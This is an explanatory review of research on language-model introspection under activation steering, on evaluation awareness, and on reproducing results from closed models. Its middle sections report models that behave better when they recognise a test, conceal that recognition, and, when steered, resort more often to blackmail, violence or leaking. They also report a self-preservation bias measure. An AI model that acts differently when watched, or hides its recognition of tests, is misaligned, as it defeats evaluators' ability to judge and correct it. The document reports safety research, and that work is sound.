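Vogel and three colleagues then extended the work in *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek et al., 2026). They used the same model and first-turn steering, so the post and the paper amount to one replication. They injected nine concepts and tried 24 prompts, which combined four descriptions of the experiment with six choices of background text. On average, injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3% with the basic prompt, and from 0.8% to 39.9% with the text about introspection.

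The most effective prompts asked whether some concept seemed particularly salient, without mentioning activations. With these prompts, the model was right 68% to 84% of the time, averaged over trials with and without injection, compared with 50% by chance. Strangely, the top score came from adding Latin filler. But as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge, a model steered towards bread could find bread salient without registering that anyone had edited it. The model also did about as well when the prompt wrongly said that the researchers had fine-tuned its weights, so it probably can't tell what kind of change they made.

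Their controls for a bias towards "yes" gave mixed results. Injection barely affected answers to simple factual questions, and random noise of equal length had almost no effect on the introspection question. For questions that rest on common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, injection raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points. Under several prompts, the increase was larger than for the introspection question. Injection may therefore push the model towards "yes" when it is unsure.

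The team also asked the model to pick the injected concept from a list, and measured the mutual information between the injected concept and the model's choice:

I = H(choice) − H(choice | injected concept)

H is uncertainty in bits, so I is how much knowing the injected concept reduces uncertainty about the choice. With nine equally likely concepts, perfect identification would give log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, and choices unrelated to the injection would give zero. The text about introspection raised the figure from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, roughly the information gained by halving the list of candidates. Some other prompts raised it further, to as much as 1.66 bits.

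These averages combine very different results for different concepts. With the text about introspection, the model chose "programming" 99.7% of the time when that was the right answer, but it also chose that answer 43% of the time overall. It almost never identified "bread".

These readings came from layer 62 of 64, using the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate activation by the output matrix as though it were the final activation. For the yes-or-no question, the lens showed a signal from about layer 48. With injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62, then dropped sharply in the last few layers. The drop could mean that later layers suppress an accurate report, but it isn't clear how literally to take an intermediate reading, since the model never chooses a word directly from those layers.

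### What changed in larger models

The team repeated the tests on two larger models, and both showed some sign of the effect. With the text about introspection in the prompt, Qwen2.5 72B reached an accuracy of 88.6%, compared with 69.6% for the 32-billion-parameter model. In Llama 3.3 70B, the same text instead lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, largely because the model now answered "yes" in 97% of the trials without an injection.

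In the smaller Qwen model, prompts that made it report more of the real injections also tended to make it better at identifying the injected concept (correlation 0.68), which suggested that a single ability was behind both. This result also failed to carry over to Llama 70B and Qwen 72B, where the correlations were 0.23 and 0.19, neither distinguishable from zero.

Even the original correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. It uses the probability of "yes" after an injection and ignores false positives, so a prompt that encourages "yes" in every trial also scores well. The model also identified concepts best under a prompt where it couldn't tell injection trials from control trials. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues now suggest that the link between detection and identification may depend on the model.

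### Detecting a disturbance and guessing its content

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that detecting an injected concept is largely separate from identifying it. On their account, the injection causes a general signal that something is unusual, and the model then guesses the concept. The injection also makes that concept a more likely guess, so the model sometimes names it correctly without having identified it internally.

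They returned to a design much closer to Lindsey's, with sampled answers and continuous steering, and used two of the largest open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They ran over 60,000 injection trials on Qwen alone, covering 821 concepts and many combinations of layer and strength.

| Model | Reported an injection, at the best layer | Also named the concept, at the best layer | Reported one without an injection |
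|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

Claude's 20% should be compared with the middle column, because Lindsey also required the model to name the right concept. The first column, where the open models look much better than Claude, measures something easier. Even the middle column is only an approximate comparison, because Lederman and Mahowald left incoherent answers out of their percentages and averaged over several injection strengths. The best layer for naming the concept in Qwen also differed from the best layer for reporting an injection.

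When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. Other wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant and common words, whatever concept the team had injected. Qwen assigned "apple" a probability of 97% when told to name a word, so many of these guesses were probably defaults. However, the team had told their grader to be extremely lenient about what counted as correct, so near misses may have counted as successes. That would make the wrong guesses look less related to the injected concepts than they were.

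### Closer controls for a bias towards "yes"

Lederman and Mahowald, like Lindsey, found little bias towards "yes" on simple questions with obvious answers, such as one about breathing underwater. They then asked questions that resembled the introspection prompt but should still get a "no", such as whether the researcher had injected a thought into a different model. At many layers, the steered Qwen answered "yes" to this question as often as to the one about itself. At those layers, its apparent introspection could be a bias towards "yes" in conversations about injected thoughts, which the simple questions would not reveal.

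The researchers therefore concentrated on layers and strengths where the model answered "yes" much more often when asked about itself. At one of these settings, the model still claimed in 29% of coherent answers to feel as though it had hands, and said in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate at which it reported injections at that layer. Some of the effect remained, but these closer questions accounted for much more of it than the simple ones had.

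### Stopping the steering before the answer

If the model identifies the concept when it detects the injection, it should still be able to name the concept after the steering stops. Lederman and Mahowald tested this in Qwen by steering only until the end of the question. Qwen reported injections about as often as with continuous steering, but for injections at layers 50 to 90 it mentioned the right concept much less often. Steering during the answer apparently accounted for much of its success at naming concepts injected at those layers under continuous steering.

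For injections at layers 20 to 40, stopping the steering made no clear difference to how often the model mentioned the concept. These include the layers with the strongest evidence of detection, where the model's answers about itself differed most clearly from its answers about another model. The evidence that detection is separate from identification is therefore weakest at those layers.

Two other experiments do support the separation between detection and identification. When the team replaced the model's "Ok." with the concept word, as in "Bread.", correct identification rose more than detection at every layer in both models. That isn't very surprising, because the word gives away the answer, but neither model began reporting injections that hadn't happened. The team also measured how far into its answer Qwen named a concept. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words. Right ones came after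 about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 at layer 35, perhaps because the steering needed time to overcome the default guess.

These results change how *Latent Introspection* can be interpreted. A model that picks the injected concept from a list has kept some trace of the injection, but the trace may influence its choice without the model recognising where it came from. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge this limit on their identification results.

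### An edit, or anything unusual?

A model might notice something unusual without detecting that its activations were edited. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out that "someone edited my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials in Lindsey's experiment. They added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept but nobody edited its activations.

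At first, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's basic pattern, detecting a fair number of injections with few false positives. But both models also reported injected thoughts when given the prompt about an obsession. That answer isn't unreasonable if the only other option is that nothing happened, so Singh and colleagues added an option for manipulation through the text. Llama then performed near chance, mostly choosing the injection option, while Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced the basic result, but failed when given three options.

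These models therefore haven't shown that they can recognise an edit specifically, because a general sense that something is out of place would also explain their answers. The experiment doesn't rule out the more specific ability, and the researchers think training could probably teach models to tell an edit from other things that seem out of place.

They also found that Qwen2.5 72B almost never reported an injection, whereas Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found strong signals in the same model. Different prompts probably explain much of this discrepancy. In *Latent Introspection*, the model's accuracy was 55% when the prompt correctly described the injection but had no background text, and 79% to 94% with any of the five background texts, including one about gardening.

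### The components behind detection

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), co-written by Lindsey, investigates which parts of a model produce these reports. It mostly uses Gemma 3 27B, because Gemma Scope 2 includes transcoders for that model. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so researchers can trace how the MLP turns some features into others.

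The team injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62, then replaced the MLP output in each later layer, one layer at a time, with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing the layer 45 MLP's output had the largest effect, cutting detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. This MLP was also the only component that significantly raised detection when the team copied its activations from an injected run into an ordinary one. Replacing the output of any single attention layer had little effect.

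Within the MLPs, the team found "gate features", which promote the answer "No". The main one is most active when there is no injection, and becomes less active as the injection gets stronger in either direction. To test whether these features affect the answer, the team returned up to 200 of them to their normal values during an injection, and the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When the team copied the features' values from injected runs into runs without an injection, the model reported injections up to 25.1% of the time.

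An injection affects the gates through a very large number of other features, which the team calls evidence carriers, each contributing only a little. Some respond to particular subjects, such as geology when the concept is granite, and others to general properties of text, such as interjections. When the team removed the carriers' response to the injection, the main gate became about twice as active. Many weak signals feeding a few shared gates would explain how a model can detect many different concepts without being able to say which one it has detected.

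Naming the concept depended mostly on other, later parts of the model. When the team made the model begin its answer with a statement that it had detected a thought, returning the gates to normal reduced correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. This result and Lederman and Mahowald's experiments both suggest that detecting a concept and identifying it are largely separate, though they may overlap.

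### Testing the simple explanations

Perhaps some concept vectors merely point partly along a direction for "yes". Call that direction d, and suppose the model reports an injection v whenever v · d exceeds a threshold t. The model doesn't report an injection when v is zero, so t can't be negative. If v · d is greater than t, then −v · d is negative and therefore below t, so v and −v can't both cause a report.

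The team tested whether a single direction explains detection by taking differences between pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected, then injecting A − B and B − A separately. In 23.3% of 1,000 pairs, both injections caused reports, so a single direction can't fully explain detection, though it may contribute. Swapping the component along the direction that best separated detected from undetected concepts lowered detection from 66.1% to 39.0%, while swapping everything else lowered it to 44.4%.

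The 200 features that most strongly promoted "Yes" also had no meaningful effect on detection. This is good evidence against a simple bias towards "yes" in Gemma, but not necessarily in other models. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Godet found that steering shifted Mistral-22B towards "yes" by similar amounts on introspection questions and unrelated ones. He later found above-chance detection in a test that required no yes-or-no answer, so such a bias and some real detection can coexist.

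### What training adds

Lindsey found that Claude base models, which have had no assistant training, gave many false positives and didn't detect injections reliably. Experiments on open models reproduced this result and narrowed down the cause. Gemma's base model reported an injected thought in 42.3% of trials where there was none, and about as often when there was one.

The team used published checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B to test each stage of training. The model couldn't distinguish injections from control trials after fine-tuning on example answers, but it could after the next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it on pairs of answers to favour the better one. The team then ran their own training from the checkpoint before DPO. The detection rate was 14.4 percentage points higher than the false positive rate after DPO, but 13.5 points lower after training only on the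 better answers. The training pairs didn't need to cover any particular subject.

Much of the improvement came from eliminating false positives. The main gate also responded much less clearly to injections in Gemma's base model, so preference training seems to build up a default "no" that an injection can overcome. It is still unclear why comparing good and bad answers has this effect.

Later training can also hide the ability. Interfering with Gemma's learned refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives from zero to 7.3%. In a separate experiment, training a single vector to improve the reports raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points without any false positives, but the gates then mattered less. The improvement may therefore come partly from a different mechanism, so it doesn't necessarily show how much the original model could have detected.

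### Detection is not experience

When the researchers injected the concept "constellations", Claude described a sudden awareness of Orion and the Big Dipper. Lindsey could verify only that Claude reported an injection and named the right concept. The rest of the description may be made up, and he makes no claim about subjective experience. The mechanism study likewise says that its results aren't evidence of consciousness.

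The same reports could come from a very simple process. Singh and colleagues describe a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation's length exceeds some limit. Its reports would be caused by its internal state and could be highly accurate, but the program wouldn't represent that state as its own. Gemma's circuit is more complicated, but that alone doesn't show that it represents anything about itself.

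*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) shows that an internal state can also affect behaviour without producing a report. An injected "pain state" changed a model's behaviour, and probes could still detect it where the answer formed. The model could learn to name the state perfectly, but without that training its reports exceeded those under matched controls in only one case, by 2.2 percentage points. "Pain" here is a name for a pattern of activations. Neither the presence nor the absence of reports would show whether the model felt anything.

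### What replication settled, and what only Anthropic can check

Experiments on open models show that Lindsey's basic pattern isn't unique to Claude. Several open models report injections in a fair share of trials and almost never report one when nothing was injected. In Gemma, researchers have also traced much of the effect to particular components, so it isn't just the result of a lucky choice of prompts.

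The open-model results also change how we should read Claude's 20% success rate. That rate is for one prompt and one set of settings, and in open models a different prompt can make an almost invisible signal strong, or the reverse. It also combines detecting a disturbance with naming a concept, which open models seem to do largely by different means. Lindsey's evidence against a bias towards "yes" also looks weaker, because his control questions were unrelated to injected thoughts, and questions of that kind were the easy ones for Qwen3 235B.

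Only Anthropic can ask Claude the harder questions during an injection, such as whether it feels as though it has hands or whether another model has an injected thought. Outsiders also can't look for gate features inside Claude, or stop the steering before it answers to see whether it can still name the concept. Singh and colleagues note that nobody outside Anthropic has access to the model Lindsey tested, so they couldn't directly check whether it confuses an edit with an unusual prompt.

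## Can edits correct for a model that suspects a test?

Developers test a model before release to estimate how it will behave once people use it. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will overstate how well it behaves in use. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", whether the model states it or only represents it internally. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 that year, could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception.

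An edit that makes the model less likely to recognise a test provides a second measurement. Let r be the share of test prompts that the model recognises, m(1) its rate of misbehaviour on those prompts, and m(0) its rate on the others. Then

measured rate = r · m(1) + (1 − r) · m(0)

Suppose the model recognises 80% of the prompts as tests, and misbehaves on 2% of those and 10% of the rest. The measured rate of misbehaviour is then 3.6%, although the rate in ordinary use would be 10%. If an edit lowers r, the share of prompts the model recognises as tests, to 30%, the measured rate rises to 7.6%. A straight line through the two results gives 10% at r = 0.

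But the measured rate would also be 7.6% if the edit left r at 80% and made the model misbehave 4 percentage points more often on every kind of prompt. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a way to measure r or a model whose behaviour in ordinary use they already know.

### A model with a known answer

For *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a model that acts differently when it suspects a test. It is a model organism, a model trained to have some property so that researchers can study it. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026), the model adds type hints (notes about what kind of value a variable holds) to Python code during evaluations and leaves them out in deployment, meaning ordinary use. These hints are harmless and easy to count.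 The model also treats any interaction with a certain fictional evaluation company as an evaluation.

Hua's team had trained the model to write type hints only when it thought it was being tested, so they knew it should write none otherwise. They found that steering it towards deployment reduced its use of type hints.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) explain in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* how to compute the direction, which they rebuilt for six other open models. They used 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one says the model is talking to a real user and the other says it is talking to an AI evaluator. The direction is the mean activation at the last token of the real-user prompts minus the mean for the evaluator prompts, so it points towards deployment. A direction computed from code with and without type hints would be useless here,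 because it could remove the hints without affecting whether the model recognised the test.

Outsiders need the model's weights to build a test case like this. They first have to train the model on a large amount of invented text (Donnelly's team used about 90 million tokens, roughly as many as Hua's team). A company's fine-tuning service might allow that training on a closed model, but it wouldn't let them edit the activations afterwards.

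### Steering compared with prompting

Donnelly and colleagues built a second model organism by training Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 synthetic documents about X100, a fictional family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to keep adding the symbol but stop discussing evaluations in its reasoning. It recognises tests from ordinary cues, such as a rigid answer format, rather than from a special trigger like Hua's fictional company.

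The team told the model that it was an X100 model, then tried to change whether it thought it was being tested. They either added a sentence to its instructions or steered it with Hua's direction, which they had computed from the original Qwen model. They steered at six layers, each time by 12% of the activation's length. These are the shares of answers that contained §:

| Prompts | No change | Told it is deployed | Told it is not being evaluated | Steered towards deployment |
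|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 99.7% | 98.3% | 0.1% | 90.6% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9% | 97.9% | 0.5% | 79.1% |
| BBH (reasoning) | 63.2% | 61.0% | 0.9% | 37.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 7.6% | 0.2% | 0.9% |

Steering almost eliminated the symbol where it was already uncommon, but most of its occurrences remained on the tests that the model nearly always recognised. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated worked much better on those tests. Telling it that it was deployed had little effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be tested.

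The plain denial worked on this model but may not work on others. This model had learned a rule about whether it was being evaluated, and the denial addressed that rule directly. A model that already suspects a test might ignore the denial or take it as further evidence of a test. The main advantage of steering here is that it doesn't depend on the model believing a sentence.

### What developers found in their own models

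Anthropic has used this kind of edit on several closed Claude models. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the company found that features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during Sonnet 4.5's training. These features were active when the model read a series of emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When Anthropic suppressed the features, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

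Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* concludes that recognising evaluations influenced some of the model's behaviour, even when the model didn't mention being tested. But under every edit Anthropic tried, Sonnet 4.5 behaved at least about as well as earlier models such as Claude Opus 4.1, and usually better. The edited scores served as a stress test, and Anthropic didn't claim they showed the true rate of misbehaviour in real use.

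The card also warns against assuming that the model was being strategic, because recognising a test could simply remind it of its ethical principles. The features also predicted only weakly which runs would include a remark about being tested and, among runs without one, which would end in misbehaviour.

Anthropic did similar work on Claude Opus 4.5. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a system-card passage describing one steering vector that raised a Claude model's misbehaviour above the unsteered rates for Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, though the rate stayed below Sonnet 4.5's. Other vectors and random controls had much smaller effects, which is evidence that this vector did more than disturb the model.

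The commentary *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky's Case* says that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed its awareness of tests. The largest increases were in cooperating with human misuse and following harmful system prompts. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations largely distinguished evaluations from real use. Anthropic described the effects on behaviour so far as "modest".

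### A direction for bookshelves

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried the method from the Opus 4.6 card on GLM-5, a large open-weight model. Smith describes the results in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news article whose details deserve some caution. The team used a test that gives the model an opportunity to commit blackmail. For comparison with the evaluation direction, they also computed directions from pairs of sentences that had nothing to do with tests or ethics. One pair differed only in whether a woman put a book on the top shelf or the bottom shelf.

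The shelf direction changed the rate of blackmail about as much as the evaluation direction did. Steering towards "bottom shelf" usually led to blackmail. Steering towards "top shelf" led to none, and the model often wrote that it was being evaluated.

The result casts doubt on what the evaluation direction represents. It doesn't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's finding that random controls had smaller effects, because random directions are weaker controls than a direction computed from real sentences. The two results also come from different models.

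Recognising the test may still have affected GLM-5's behaviour. Steering towards "top shelf" made the model mention evaluations more and stopped the blackmail, as we would expect if the shelf direction happened to affect recognition, which then affected behaviour. The steering could also have changed the two separately. The first explanation fits less well with another GLM-5 result, in which one vector could make the model mention evaluations less often and also behave better in the runs where it didn't mention them. According to Smith, the AISI team nevertheless thought that Anthropic's experiments were probably detecting a real effect of evaluation awareness.

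### Does the edit change behaviour directly?

Results from *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) show how hard it is to tell whether an edit works by changing the model's recognition of a test. The paper reports steering Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B with a method based on Hua's. Steering to suppress evaluation awareness left the model's self-preservation score nearly unchanged. Steering to increase awareness lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9%, but keywords suggesting awareness rose only from 0.8% to 5.2%.

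If the keywords appeared in 5.2% of answers, that increase alone is far too small to explain a drop of nearly 17 points. The model may have recognised the test in many other answers without mentioning it, or the edit may have directly reduced its tendency towards self-preservation.

A score that doesn't change under suppression is ambiguous too. Recognition may not have been affecting the score, there may have been little recognition to suppress, or the direction may have been poor. Heidari and colleagues tested a direction of this kind on Nemotron. When they read it at the last token, it distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones only in the earliest layers.

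A model's awareness that it is being tested may also be hard to separate from sycophancy towards the tester. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that steering GPT-OSS-20b with sycophancy features increased its evaluation awareness about as much as steering it with scheming features. An edit meant to reduce evaluation awareness might therefore also reduce sycophancy, which could itself change the model's behaviour.

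The model's idea of who is judging it can matter as well. *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* describes a direction in Qwen3.6-27B computed from prompts saying that either a script or a person would grade the answer. The model expected grading in both cases, but steering towards the script made it more willing to take violent actions. A reader then repeated some of the tests with a random vector of equal length. These are the rates of misbehaviour when steering in each direction at the higher of two strengths:

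| Vector | Murder scenario | Leaking scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Script or person (towards person / towards script) | 14% / 84% | 34% / 92% |
| Random (one way / the other) | 54% / 36% | 94% / 48% |

In the murder scenario, the grading direction had a much larger effect than the random vector. In the leaking scenario, the random vector changed the rate by 46 points, compared with 58 for the grading direction. The reader called the work rushed and used only one random vector, so the exact figures mean little, but much of the grading direction's effect in the leaking scenario could come from disturbing the activations in general.

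One way to test for a direct effect is to apply the same edit in conversations that the model already takes to be real. If steering towards deployment makes the model behave worse there too, the edit is probably changing behaviour directly. If behaviour changes only on prompts that the model would otherwise recognise as tests, that is evidence that the edit works by changing whether the model recognises a test. Hua's model organism makes the check simpler, because the prompt pairs used to derive the direction have no obvious connection with type hints.

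### Trained habits and natural ones

Model organisms may differ from frontier models in how they acquire their response to tests. Researchers gave Hua's model its habit through a short period of extra training, whereas a frontier model's response may develop gradually and depend on many parts of the network. An edit that removes the habit from Hua's model might therefore fail on a frontier model. It might also fail because larger models may recover from steering, as *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues.

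Donnelly's model partly addresses this concern, because its recognition of tests resembles something the original Qwen model already did. The trained model was more likely to write § on prompts where Qwen's reasoning had included a remark that the prompt looked like a test question (rank correlation 0.42). But the correlation was slightly negative (−0.09) for remarks about the intent behind a request, for example that someone was checking whether the model would refuse.

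That gap matters because suspicion about intent was most common on safety tests. The trained model wrote § in 99.7% of answers on MMLU but only 5% on HarmBench. It is therefore a good stand-in for a model that thinks it is taking an exam, but a poor one for a model that suspects someone is trying to catch it misbehaving. The Claude results are more relevant here because nobody deliberately trained those models to behave differently under test, but nobody knows the right answer for them in advance.

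### Recognising a test without mentioning it

A steered model that stops mentioning tests may still recognise them. Donnelly and colleagues cite AISI's comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6. When AISI asked the models after an interaction, the rate at which they identified evaluations rose from 12.5% for Opus 4.5 to 45.5% for Opus 4.6. But the rate at which they mentioned being evaluated without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer who looked only at unprompted mentions would have concluded that the newer model recognised fewer tests.

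The system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison, omits full results from tests of blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime because the model had often said that it was being tested. Anthropic expected that the model had also recognised the test in many runs where it said nothing.

Reading the activations should help, but the available methods aren't reliable enough yet. Heidari's team found a direction that distinguished test prompts from ordinary conversations in all six models at the best layer. However, scores along that direction barely predicted which individual answers would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19. Subtracting the deployment direction could still make models talk about tests. In Qwen3-8B, it raised the average score for such remarks by about 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 3. Adding the direction could do little to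 reduce these remarks, because at least 93.9% of unsteered answers contained none.

Donnelly's team used § to check the readings more directly. They asked how well each method could predict the symbol from activations just before the model began its reasoning. Their measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case with the symbol scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. These are the medians over four sets of prompts:

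| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Hua's direction | 0.485 |
| Best of ten linear probes | 0.661 |
| Best reading with the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into likely words | 0.717 |
| Best reading with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations | 0.632 |

The last three figures probably overstate the results slightly, because the team picked the best of several readings. Hua's direction did no better than guessing, although steering with it had clearly changed how often § appeared. A direction can therefore be useful for making an edit even if it can't be used to check whether the edit has worked.

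This matters for the Claude results because Anthropic also used an activation oracle to estimate unspoken awareness in its blackmail test. The passage Ivanov quotes reports very high rates without steering. The oracle for Claude may be better than the one for Qwen, but outsiders can't check it against a model with a known answer. Without a reliable estimate of r, the formula at the start of this section can't turn an edited score into a rate for ordinary use.

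More realistic tests avoid some of these difficulties by giving the model less to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test set-up whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real deployment data. Anthropic similarly concluded in its system card for Sonnet 4.5 that even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived tests would probably not be enough, and that developers also need to see it act normally in realistic, high-stakes situations.

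## Can other researchers reproduce the result?

Outside researchers could never edit the Claude models used in the experiments on introspection and evaluation awareness, and they can no longer send prompts to most of them. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests to retired models fail. Anthropic retired the two models that did best in Lindsey's introspection tests, Opus 4 on 15 June 2026 and Opus 4.1 on 5 August. It retired Sonnet 4.5, whose recognition of tests it had tried to suppress, on 30 November.

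Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model, such as Qwen2.5 7B, and enough hardware can rerun an experiment on it years later. But the second run may differ from the first for several reasons, and even a perfect match would not show that the original conclusion was right.

### Three problems with closed models

Michaelov and colleagues describe three obstacles to drawing scientific conclusions from a closed model, one of which they call the versioning problem. A result about a model is useful later only if the model's name still refers to the same system. ChatGPT changes regularly, and OpenAI has not always announced the changes. GPT-4o had three dated versions, and the default could move from one to another. Some products also adapt to a user's earlier conversations, so two people may get different behaviour on the same day.

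A chat product contains more than a language model, so it can be hard to tell which part produced a result. The product may add a hidden system prompt (instructions that the provider places before the user's text), a filter on the answers, web search or a calculator. If it does well at arithmetic, the calculator may be the reason. Providers also rarely explain how their software picks each token from the model's probabilities, and the method can change the text considerably.

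With a closed model, users may lack the output probabilities as well as the activations. A doctor who wants to know how confident a model is in a diagnosis can ask it for a percentage, but that number may not reflect the probability the model assigned to its answer. Researchers face the same difficulty when they test grammar. They can compare the probabilities that an open-weight model assigns to a correct sentence and an incorrect one, but they have to ask a closed model which sentence is correct. That is a different task, and it tends to favour larger and more heavily fine-tuned models.

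How much these problems matter depends on what the researcher wants to show:

| Research aim | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that some behaviour can occur | Yes | Yes |
| Producing solutions that others can verify, such as proofs | Yes | Yes |
| Measuring how a model behaves | Only in principle, with stable versions | Yes |
| Comparing models | Only in principle, if credit assignment is also solved | Yes |
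| Explaining behaviour from outputs | Only in principle, if all three problems are solved | Yes |
| Explaining behaviour from internal mechanisms | No | Sometimes |

Activation edits belong in the last row of the table. Open weights are only sometimes enough to reproduce a result in that row, because the explanation may also depend on the training data or code.

These obstacles prevent researchers outside Anthropic from checking the result. Anthropic's own staff could still do the experiments properly, because they had Claude's weights and could keep the version fixed. Outsiders can reasonably treat Lindsey's result as evidence that the behaviour occurred in those models, but they have to rely on Anthropic for the details.

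### Prime numbers in 2023

The best-known case of a closed model changing is GPT-4 in 2023. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared its March and June versions. In the first version of the paper, they asked each one whether 500 numbers were prime, and the share of correct answers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

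But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor pointed this out in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested both versions on 500 composite numbers, which have factors other than one and themselves. The March version almost always guessed that a number was prime, and the June version that it was composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but that nothing in the paper showed a loss of ability.

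In their revised test, Chen and colleagues used 500 primes and 500 composites, and accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version called nearly every number composite, which is correct for half the numbers in the test. It had also stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4.

The March score of 84% is weak evidence of skill because a very simple rule does almost as well. About 67% of the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are even or end in 5. A model that called those composite and everything else prime would get all the primes and 67% of the composites right, or 84% overall. Narayanan and Kapoor had avoided this problem by leaving out composites with a factor below 30. The match doesn't prove that GPT-4 used such a rule, and when Chen's team read eight of its answers, they found the reasoning mostly sound.

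More experiments on the March version could have helped decide between these readings. But OpenAI shut that version down on 26 March 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page, and planned to shut down the June version on 23 October.

### What retirement ends

Retiring a single model can affect many papers. *The benefits of open-source AI* (Blankvoort, 2026) reports that nearly a hundred papers had used Codex, a model for writing code, when OpenAI announced in March 2023 that it was discontinuing it. Blankvoort writes for an index that promotes open models, but Anthropic also lists researchers' loss of access among the downsides of retiring a model.

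A model can remain available after it is retired. Claude Opus 3 officially retired in January 2026, but Anthropic kept it available to paying users, as The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports. Some cloud companies that offer Claude also set their own retirement dates. Anthropic keeps the weights of its retired models and hopes to make them publicly available again one day, but researchers can't count on having a model back by any particular date.

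Experimental settings can also become unavailable. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. Starting with the version dated 21 October 2026, Anthropic's API rejects any request that sets a temperature. Researchers using that version can't set the temperature to zero to repeat an older test, even if the model is still running.

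The original study of emergent misalignment shows how closed and open models differ here, because it used both. OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs from its remaining self-serve customers on 6 January 2027, and will shut down the last GPT-4o versions, including fine-tuned copies, on 14 January. It may sell some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but most outsiders will be unable to repeat Betley's GPT-4o experiment. Researchers will still be able to repeat the Qwen2.5-Coder-32B experiment, as Drake and Eberstadt already have, getting a fairly similar rate of misaligned answers.

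### The same weights can give different answers

The same weights often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test in which Qwen3-235B was asked to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed in a sentence about Feynman's birthplace, where 992 of the 1,000 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

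The differences start with rounding. Computers store most numbers in a model to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Then

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 each time

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101, because 100.8 rounds to 101

A model adds up thousands of numbers at every step. If two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference in these sums can change which one the model picks, and all the text after it may be different.

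When a language model generates text, the order of addition, which affects rounding, can vary between runs. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this happens because a server handles requests in batches, and the software splits up long sums differently for different batch sizes. The numbers behind one person's answer therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. The lab rejects a common explanation, which is that the parts of a graphics processor finish at unpredictable times and the software adds up their results as they arrive. When the team repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times, the results were identical to the last bit.

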